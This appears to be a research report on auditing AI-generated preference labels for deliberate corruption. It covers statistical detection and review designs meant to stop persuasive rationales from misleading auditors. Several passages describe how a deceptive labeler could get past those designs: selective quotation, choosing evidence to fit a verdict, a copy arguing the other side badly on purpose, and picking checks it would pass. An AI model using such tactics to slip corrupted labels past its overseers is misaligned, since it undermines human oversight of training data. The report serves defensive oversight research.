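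Counting flags is impractical for detecting rare corruption, even if the team knows f exactly. Corruption raises the flag rate by only p(c − f), which is half a percentage point at the higher catch rate and a quarter of a point at the lower one. To tell 1 percent corruption from none, with a 5 percent chance of error either way, a team would need about 41,000 labels at the higher catch rate and 159,000 at the lower. The required sample is roughly inversely proportional to the square of c − f, so the fall in the catch rate makes it almost four times as large, compared with 1.7 times when there are no false alarms.

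Resolving each flag takes far less work. Meletis and colleagues note that when a disease is rare or absent, investigators follow up every positive test until they confirm it or rule it out, which lets them treat the false alarm rate as zero. An audit team could give its roughly 30 flags to a second reviewer who checks each one thoroughly, for instance by comparing the interest in the credit-card case. The formula for a clean audit then applies again, but the catch rate must be lowered to account for true flags the second reviewer wrongly overturns. If that reviewer reads the same rationale and overturns 30 percent of the true flags, a catch rate of 34.9 percent becomes 24.4 percent, and the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of a confirmed catch rises from 857 to 1,225.

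### Estimating how many labels are corrupted

A team may want an estimate of p as well as a warning. The flag rate q combines true and false flags:

q = pc + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (c − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in the same way.

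If 5 percent of labels are corrupted, the false alarm rate is 10 percent and the catch rate is 34.9 percent, auditors will flag 11.2 percent of labels. With the right catch rate, the formula returns 5 percent. But if the team had tested its auditors on errors with weaker rationales, it might believe that they catch 59 percent. It would then divide the same excess over the false alarm rate, about 1.2 points, by 0.49 instead of 0.249, and estimate that only 2.5 percent of labels are corrupted.

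The same mistake would halve the estimate at any level of corruption, and a larger audit would not correct it. The mistake also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. With 1,000 audited labels, the 95 percent margin of error is about 8 percentage points with the right catch rate, but the team would calculate about 4 with the wrong one. Either way, the team could not rule out zero corruption.

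Errors in the false alarm rate can distort the estimate more when corruption is rare. If f is 12 percent but the team believes it is 10, the estimate in this example rises from 5 to almost 13 percent, even with the right catch rate. If f is 8 percent, the estimate is negative, which shows that one of the assumed rates is wrong. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in which 5.3 percent of pregnant women tested positive for HIV and the corrected estimate was 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's false alarm rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

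More data of the same kind would reduce that uncertainty, but would not help if the rates came from the wrong setting. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the effect of measuring an AI judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions, the equivalent of c − f for one judge was 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. Reusing the rates could make the less accurate model look better. An audit team takes the same risk if it measures its auditors' catch rate on an honest labeler's mistakes and applies it to a compromised labeler that argues better.

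The assumed false alarm rate of 10 percent is also much lower than the rate implied by the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The readers' overall error rate after the model's training was 58.5 percent. If about half the answers were wrong, the readers must have rejected or been unsure about roughly 52 percent of the right answers, compared with 35 percent of the wrong ones. If auditors performed like these readers, the flag rate would fall as corruption rose.

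### Corruption concentrated in one subject

The formulas so far use the average corruption rate, but an attacker may care about only one subject. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, with 1,000 on each of 100 subjects, and 200 of the labels about consumer debt are corrupted. The corruption rate is 0.2 percent overall but 20 percent within that subject. The table compares three ways to draw 1,000 labels for an audit, assuming the team resolves all false alarms.

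| Sample of 1,000 labels | Labels on consumer debt | Chance of no catch (c = 59%) | Chance of no catch (c = 34.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | About 10 | 31% | 50% |
| 10 from every subject | 10 | 28% | 49% |
| 100 on consumer debt, 900 on the rest | 100 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Sampling the same number of labels from every subject barely helps here, because a uniform sample already contains about ten labels on consumer debt. It helps more if the affected subject is small. Suppose there were only 400 labels on consumer debt and 200 of them were corrupted. At the lower catch rate, checking ten labels from that subject would leave a 15 percent chance of catching no corrupted labels, while the chance with a uniform sample would still be 50 percent.

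An audit gains most by concentrating its checks where bad labels are most likely. Meletis and colleagues recommend a similar approach to testing for infection, with tests concentrated on the groups most likely to be infected. For labels, the equivalent groups might be subjects in which someone could profit from bad advice. A team that guesses wrong will check fewer labels in the subject that is actually affected.

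An audit also needs to report results by subject. Even with perfect auditors, a team could truthfully report that 99.8 percent of the labels are right when one in five labels on consumer debt is wrong. *Best-of-Venom* made models express a chosen sentiment about a single subject, so a low overall error rate does little to rule out an attack of this kind.

### Misses that come together

The formula (1 − pc)^n assumes that missing one corrupted label doesn't change the chance of missing the next. An average catch rate of 34.9 percent could mean that every auditor has about a one-in-three chance of catching each corrupted label, or that about a third of auditors always see through the labeler's style of argument and the rest never do. If one auditor reviews all 300 labels, the chance of catching nothing is 35 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second. Dividing the sample among many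 auditors brings that chance closer to the formula's value.

Similar labels cause a related problem. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard adjustment for animals that come from the same herds. If a sample includes b items from each group, and ρ measures how alike items in a group are (from 0 to 1), the team needs

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

times as many items. With ten labels from each of 30 long conversations and a ρ of 0.2, D is 2.8, so the 300 labels are worth only about 107 independent ones.

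Adding auditors does not always help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1 percent of them on average, and the majority vote of seven people missed more. A majority vote amplifies whatever most people do. Three independent auditors who each catch 59 percent of corrupted labels will catch 63 percent by majority vote, but three who each catch 34.9 percent will catch only 28 percent.

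### A catch rate that depends on how rare errors are

About half the answers in the reading experiment were wrong, but wrong labels are usually rare in an audit, and people often miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment on this effect, in which misses rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. If rarity reduced the lower catch rate in the same proportion, that rate would fall to about 26 percent, and the chance of catching no wrong labels in an audit of 300 would rise from 35 to 45 percent.

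That may be too pessimistic. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments in which the effect appeared only when people learned whether each answer was right. Auditors rarely get such feedback. However, students tested by Epping and colleagues got no feedback during the main task and still missed targets more often when they were rare. The researchers had told them in advance how many targets to expect, so telling auditors that a labeler is 99 percent accurate may itself lower the catch rate. All these experiments used images, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in people auditing preference labels with rationales.

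### When people disagree about the right label

Every formula above assumes that each label is either right or wrong, which is the assumption most likely to fail for preference labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to AI judges and assumes that people do not disagree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements.

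In practice, two people often disagree about which answer is better:

- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found diverging preferences on about 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in another. Most of the disagreements involved length, style or an ambiguous request, not mistakes.
- Experts who compared research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) agreed with one another 71.4 percent of the time, more often on law than on the arts.
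- Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, agreed on 70 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 86 percent of harmlessness comparisons.
- Ten people who repeated their own judgments after three days for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time.

An auditor who judged each pair independently might therefore reject about 30 percent of labels that another careful person would accept. With a false alarm rate of 30 percent and a catch rate of 34.9 percent, corrupting 5 percent of labels would raise the flag rate from 30 to 30.2 percent. Auditors who see the label first will probably raise fewer false alarms, but only because they are more likely to accept the labeler's choice. Having a second reviewer resolve the flags helps with the credit-card pair, where the interest settles the question, but only adds another opinion on a matter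 of taste.

Hiring different auditors could change an audit's results more than 5 percent corruption would. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared experts with crowdworkers on 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, and the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. The three AI judges that Jha tested also agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, so expert auditors might flag more of an honest labeler's work.

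Jha's results also suggest that auditors can learn more from what kinds of labels they reject than from how many they flag. The disagreements between experts and crowdworkers largely canceled out when Jha used their labels to rank six models, and both groups' labels produced the same ranking. A compromised labeler's errors would not cancel out, because they favor one side. If most of the labels auditors reject favor a detailed plan over correct arithmetic, that pattern is evidence of bias even when each rejection is debatable. Auditors will see the pattern only if the rationales have not persuaded them to accept those labels.

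## Review designs that limit the influence of the rationale

A team can try to keep rationales from lowering the catch rate by changing what auditors see and when they see it. Most experiments on such changes used questions with known answers and an AI that was wrong by accident, so estimates of how well they would work against a deliberately deceptive labeler rest partly on inference.

### Judging before seeing the label

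The simplest change is to show auditors the prompt and the two answers, have them record which is better, and only then reveal the label and the rationale. The rationale cannot influence this first choice, though it can still persuade the auditor to revise it.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had people decide whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. Some participants saw the AI's verdict beside the photographs, while others decided first and saw it only if it contradicted them. Those who decided first followed the AI less often and were more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. In another experiment, people could choose whether to see the AI's verdict, and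 when they called it up, they followed it more often than people who saw it by default. Showing auditors the rationale only on request may therefore not be enough to limit its influence.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. People who had the right answer kept it 80 percent of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed, but people who had the wrong answer switched only 34 percent of the time when the AI was right.

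Ignoring good advice does less harm in an audit than in a clinic, because a wrongly rejected label only creates a dispute for someone to resolve. Suppose a sample of 2,000 labels contains 100 wrong ones. Auditors who read the rationale first catch 35 of the wrong labels and reject 10 percent of the right ones. Auditors who judge each label before reading the rationale catch 60 and reject 30 percent of the right ones, because tastes differ. Reading first produces 225 rejections, 35 of them correct, and judging first produces 630, 60 of them correct. By having auditors judge first, the team finds 25 more wrong labels but has 405 more disputes to resolve.

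Berger and colleagues recommend that a person and the AI judge each case independently and that a second person break any tie. This design was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. But when the AI was wrong, the design was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. A wrong AI answer stands unless two people independently reject it, and the tie-breakers rejected it only 47 percent of the time.

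That rule suits a hospital whose AI is usually right, but not an audit, because it counts the labeler's answer as a vote when the audit is meant to find the labeler's errors. If two auditors each independently catch 60 percent of wrong labels, they would reject only 36 percent under the rule, since both must catch the error. A team would do better to send each disagreement to a reviewer who has more time and who does not see the rationale either.

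Reviewers can form their own judgment first without losing much of the AI's help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, clinicians scored 85 percent on diagnostic cases when they consulted an AI at the start and 82 percent when they consulted it after forming their own opinion. The difference was not significant. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75 percent. These scores are averages over all cases, so they provide little evidence about what happened when the AI was wrong.

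Auditors may still dislike the procedure. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice rated that advice as less useful than those who saw it from the start. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people did not prefer the designs that improved their performance. The methods also helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the gain may vary between auditors.

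The design fails when the auditor cannot work out the answer, because a first choice that is little better than a guess offers no protection and people abandon such choices easily. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, people who had been more confident were less likely to switch, even after the researchers accounted for who was right. A hasty first choice can also do harm. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of expert quiz players working with AI agents, reports confirmation bias when an AI's suggestion matched a player's wrong first answer. An auditor who has already picked Answer B in the credit-card pair will probably read the rationale as proof that they judged well.

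A team can keep the rationale from changing an auditor's recorded choice by counting only the choice made before the auditor reads it. The auditor may then read the rationale and comment on it, but the comment does not change the record.

### Arguments for both answers

An auditor who reads only the labeler's case may never consider the other side. Showing a written argument for each answer might fix this without a live debate. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, showing arguments for both verdicts reduced over-reliance on the AI, but participants did not know which verdict the AI favored, whereas auditors know which answer the labeler chose.

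In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people could learn the AI's own answer and knew that it was right most of the time but not always. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four hard two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They recorded a first answer and their confidence in it. Half then read an AI-written argument for each option. Everyone then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5 was right on exactly three of each person's four.

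People who read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time and the others 69 percent, not a significant difference. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. On the questions the model got wrong, people who read both arguments were significantly more accurate than the others, with no matching loss on the questions it got right. This finding was exploratory and needs to be repeated. If the whole four-point gap came from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, the gain on those questions would be about 16 points.

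When most labels are right, even a 16-point gain in the catch rate would barely raise overall accuracy. A team that dropped the second argument because it made no difference to overall accuracy could therefore be discarding a useful safeguard.

The arguments seem to have made people more cautious in general rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A typical person who began at 50 percent would have ended about 74 percent sure of the model's answer after reading both arguments, and 83 percent sure without them. The researchers found no significant evidence that the arguments increased caution more when the model was wrong than when it was right. The added caution also made people's stated confidence less accurate, because the model was usually right and the group without arguments was justified in trusting it more.

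The study also shows that giving a first answer does little to protect people who lack the knowledge to judge. Participants were right only 55 percent of the time before they consulted the model. Each faced one question that the model got wrong, and only 72 of the 192 ended with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 40, the person had drawn out contradictions from the model or pieced the answer together by asking in several ways. An auditor who reads a fixed rationale cannot question the model in these ways, and Recchia and colleagues point out that a competent deceiver would not contradict itself.

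Study 2 gave participants internet access and more time. The 106 experienced freelancers each answered 48 questions of the same kinds over several weeks. For each question, they stated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

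The lists of suggested questions did not improve accuracy. People with a list were right 73 percent of the time, and people without one were right 74 percent of the time. In the first wave of participants, those with a list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts judged that only about 40 percent of the suggested questions would have been useful to a layperson. Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each right answer.

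Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They think people may have become more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. The credit-card rationale could lead auditors into this mistake, because each claim that checked out would make the label look safer. Alternatively, the questions may have been hard to research. Ten people who did the research without any AI answer were also right 73 percent of the time, so seeing the answer first did no obvious harm on average. Their scores varied widely, though. Two of them scored 88 and 90 percent, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50 and 58 percent.

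The argument for the answer the labeler rejected has to come from a different model or a person, preferably one who has not seen the labeler's rationale. If the labeler or a copy of it writes that argument, it can leave out the decisive point, just as a compromised debater could lose on purpose.

### Evidence that auditors can check

Another approach keeps the rationale but requires it to point to outside evidence, such as a web page or a line in the user's question. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, after reading an AI's response to each. The responses were right half the time and came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often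 people gave the same answer as the AI.

| The response included | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The right-hand column shows the false acceptance rate, which is high because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong unaided. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. People accepted about as many wrong answers when they saw an explanation with sources as when they saw only the answer, so adding sources only roughly canceled the harm from the explanation.

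Visible contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent. Looking for contradictions is useful against a careless labeler, but it would not catch a deceptive one whose explanations are consistent.

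Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong and participants clicked, they reached the right answer 37 percent of the time and accepted the AI's answer the other 63 percent. When they had sources but did not click, they were right 24 percent of the time. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links themselves may have helped less than this difference suggests.

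The test conditions also favored the design. Kim and colleagues checked that every source was real and relevant, and the sources tended to be accurate, so a wrong answer often came with links that refuted it. Forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled the AI because its sources contradicted it. A compromised labeler would have no reason to supply such links. It could invent citations, and their presence alone might make the labeler seem more credible, since links made people more confident in their answers even when the AI was wrong.

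A team can easily catch invented quotations with software that rejects any rationale whose quotations don't appear word for word in the user's question or one of the two answers. Selective quotation is harder to stop. In the credit-card pair, the labeler could quote Answer B's month-by-month plan accurately but leave out the two interest rates. The team can address this by deciding what the labeler must cite. If the instructions for financial questions require the labeler to quote the user's figures and show what each answer would cost, an omission shows up as an empty field.

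### Recording evidence before the verdict

A labeler can also be made to set out its evidence before it chooses. In Tapwal and colleagues' version, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge model first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each text and quotes the passage that supports each note. It may not state a verdict at this stage or edit the notes later. It then scores each text from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes, and the totals determine the verdict. Its final justification must refer to the notes.

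This greatly reduced the effect of irrelevant labels on the five small judges. The judges changed 5 to 22 percent of their verdicts when the researchers showed them misleading labels and then the original ones, compared with 76 to 85 percent under the standard prompt. The rules partly explain this stability, since a judge that may use only fixed notes has little reason to change its scores. But when they saw no labels, the judges also rated 82 to 94 percent of the near-identical pairs as ties, which they had almost never done under the standard prompt.

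The order of the steps seems to matter more than the list of criteria. Tapwal and colleagues also tested a prompt that gave the judges the same four criteria but didn't make them fix the evidence first. Those judges still changed 76 to 82 percent of their verdicts. When the researchers padded one of the summaries with redundant text, verdicts shifted toward it by 9 to 14 percentage points with criteria alone, 4 to 11 points with the standard prompt and at most 2 points with Proof-Before-Preference. Rewriting a summary in a more assertive tone had similar effects. A criterion such as fluency may even help a judge justify rewarding padding and confidence.

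These results cover only summaries, and the researchers did not show the notes to human auditors. It is therefore still untested whether people catch more wrong labels when they read fixed notes instead of an ordinary rationale.

The method gives much less protection against a dishonest labeler. It prevents the labeler from changing its evidence to suit a verdict, but a labeler that already has a verdict in mind can choose its evidence accordingly. Cox and colleagues could often predict a model's answer before it had written any reasoning, so a labeler may have decided even when the verdict field is blank. In the credit-card pair, a labeler that wanted Answer B to win could write accurate notes on B's organization and A's brevity, score B higher for completeness, and cite the notes faithfully. The fixed notes would then make a dishonest verdict look more rigorous. Having a separate model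 collect the evidence would help, provided it did not share the labeler's aims or rubric.

### Splitting the judgment into small checks

An auditor who cannot judge a whole label may still be able to check parts of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when such checks justify accepting a claim. It borrows from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

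Its main example is a conference schedule written by an AI. To check it for conflicts, the organizer lists J requirements, such as no overlap between one speaker's two sessions. The organizer draws a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one requirement, so each draw has at least a 1/J chance of selecting a broken requirement, whatever the AI writes. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule.

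People make mistakes, so let c be the chance that the organizer carries out a check correctly, and a the chance that an honest AI supplies what the check needs. If the organizer accepts only after n passed checks, then

chance of accepting a bad schedule ≤ (1 − c/J)^n

chance of accepting a good schedule ≥ (a × c)^n

Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail through someone's mistake. With 100 requirements and a c of 0.9, the organizer would need 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 percent. With that many checks, the guarantee that a good schedule will be accepted would be practically worthless.

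Splitting works better when each check tests much of the answer. In another of the paper's examples, a person checks the product of two large tables of numbers. Multiplying the tables again would expose any error if done correctly, but a person might do it correctly only 93.8 percent of the time, so a wrong product could pass up to 6.2 percent of the time. Five easier checks, each with at least an even chance of exposing a wrong product when done correctly, lower that limit to 3.3 percent, and a correct product still passes at least 91.1 percent of the time. The advantage depends on these reliability figures, which are assumptions. If multiplying the tables were half as demanding, the single check would also meet both of the paper's targets.

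The evidence on people is limited but encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing court cases about unpaid debts. Reviewers judged separately whether each legal requirement was met, and the assistant cited evidence for each one. It raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by more than a quarter. They made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance owed and 47 percent fewer about the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing. Reviewers without the assistant judged the same requirements, so the study supports citing evidence for each requirement but doesn't show whether dividing the review into requirements helps. It also didn't test an assistant that was trying to mislead reviewers.

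Splitting an argument among judges can also fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The paper's own tests used AI models in place of people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 hard science questions, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it and accepted 6 to 9 percent of the answers. On the more difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet had no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25 percent of its right ones. Haiku chose what to ask Sonnet instead of drawing from a fixed list, so these tests do not test the guarantee. They do show how free questioning can fail when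 the problems are too hard for the verifier.

That guarantee depends on the organizer writing the list before the AI can influence it. A labeler that chose the checks could choose ones that its label would pass, as the credit-card rationale effectively does. The paper also excludes preferences and contested judgments, because its formulas apply only to claims that are either true or false. No list of requirements settles a label that rests on tone or style.

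### The designs applied to the credit-card pair

Withholding the label and rationale would prevent the labeler from influencing the auditor's first choice, but a hurried auditor might still choose Answer B because it is encouraging and detailed. An independent argument for Answer A would probably mention the $1,200 of card interest. If the labeler had to fill in a field for the cost of each answer, it would have to give either the true figures, which contradict its label, or false ones that an auditor could refute.

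A checklist does most here, because a few questions settle the matter. For advice about debt, a team might require that the preferred answer

- uses the user's figures correctly,
- recommends the cheaper course,
- leaves money for emergencies, and
- overlooks no serious risk.

Answer A meets all four requirements and Answer B fails the second. If an auditor carries out each check correctly 95 percent of the time and completes the whole list, they would catch the wrong label at least 95 percent of the time and wrongly reject a correct label for Answer A at most 19 percent of the time. If they instead drew four checks at random, with repeats, they could miss the wrong label up to 34 percent of the time, so sampling makes sense only for lists too long to finish.

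The designs also work well together. The auditor could complete the checklist and choose an answer before seeing the label. If the answer and the label differ, a second reviewer could decide between them after reading an independently written argument for each. A reviewer would see the labeler's rationale only after both people had recorded their decisions, when the team wants to know why the labeler went wrong.

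### Comparing the designs

| Design | Help against honest error | Help against deliberate deception | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Good where auditors can work out the answer | Equally good there, if only the first choice counts | More disputes over correct labels |
| Arguments for both answers | Some, in one exploratory result | Little if the labeler or a copy writes both | More reading and less accurate confidence |
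| Checkable evidence | Moderate: 6 to 10 points fewer false acceptances | Catches invented quotations but not selective ones | Time to follow sources, which most people skip |
| Evidence before the verdict | Strong against irrelevant cues in small models, untested with auditors | Little, because the labeler picks the evidence | Longer labeling and more ties |
| Small checks | Good where a short list settles the label | Good if someone else writes the list | Writing the lists, and more wrongly rejected labels as they grow |

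The ratings for deliberate deception are mostly inferences from how each design works. A team could test these ratings by planting labels it knows are wrong, each with a fluent rationale, and comparing how often its auditors catch them under different designs. The planted labels should include pairs that auditors find hard to check, because a deceptive labeler could still get wrong labels past them on those pairs if a design works only on easy ones.
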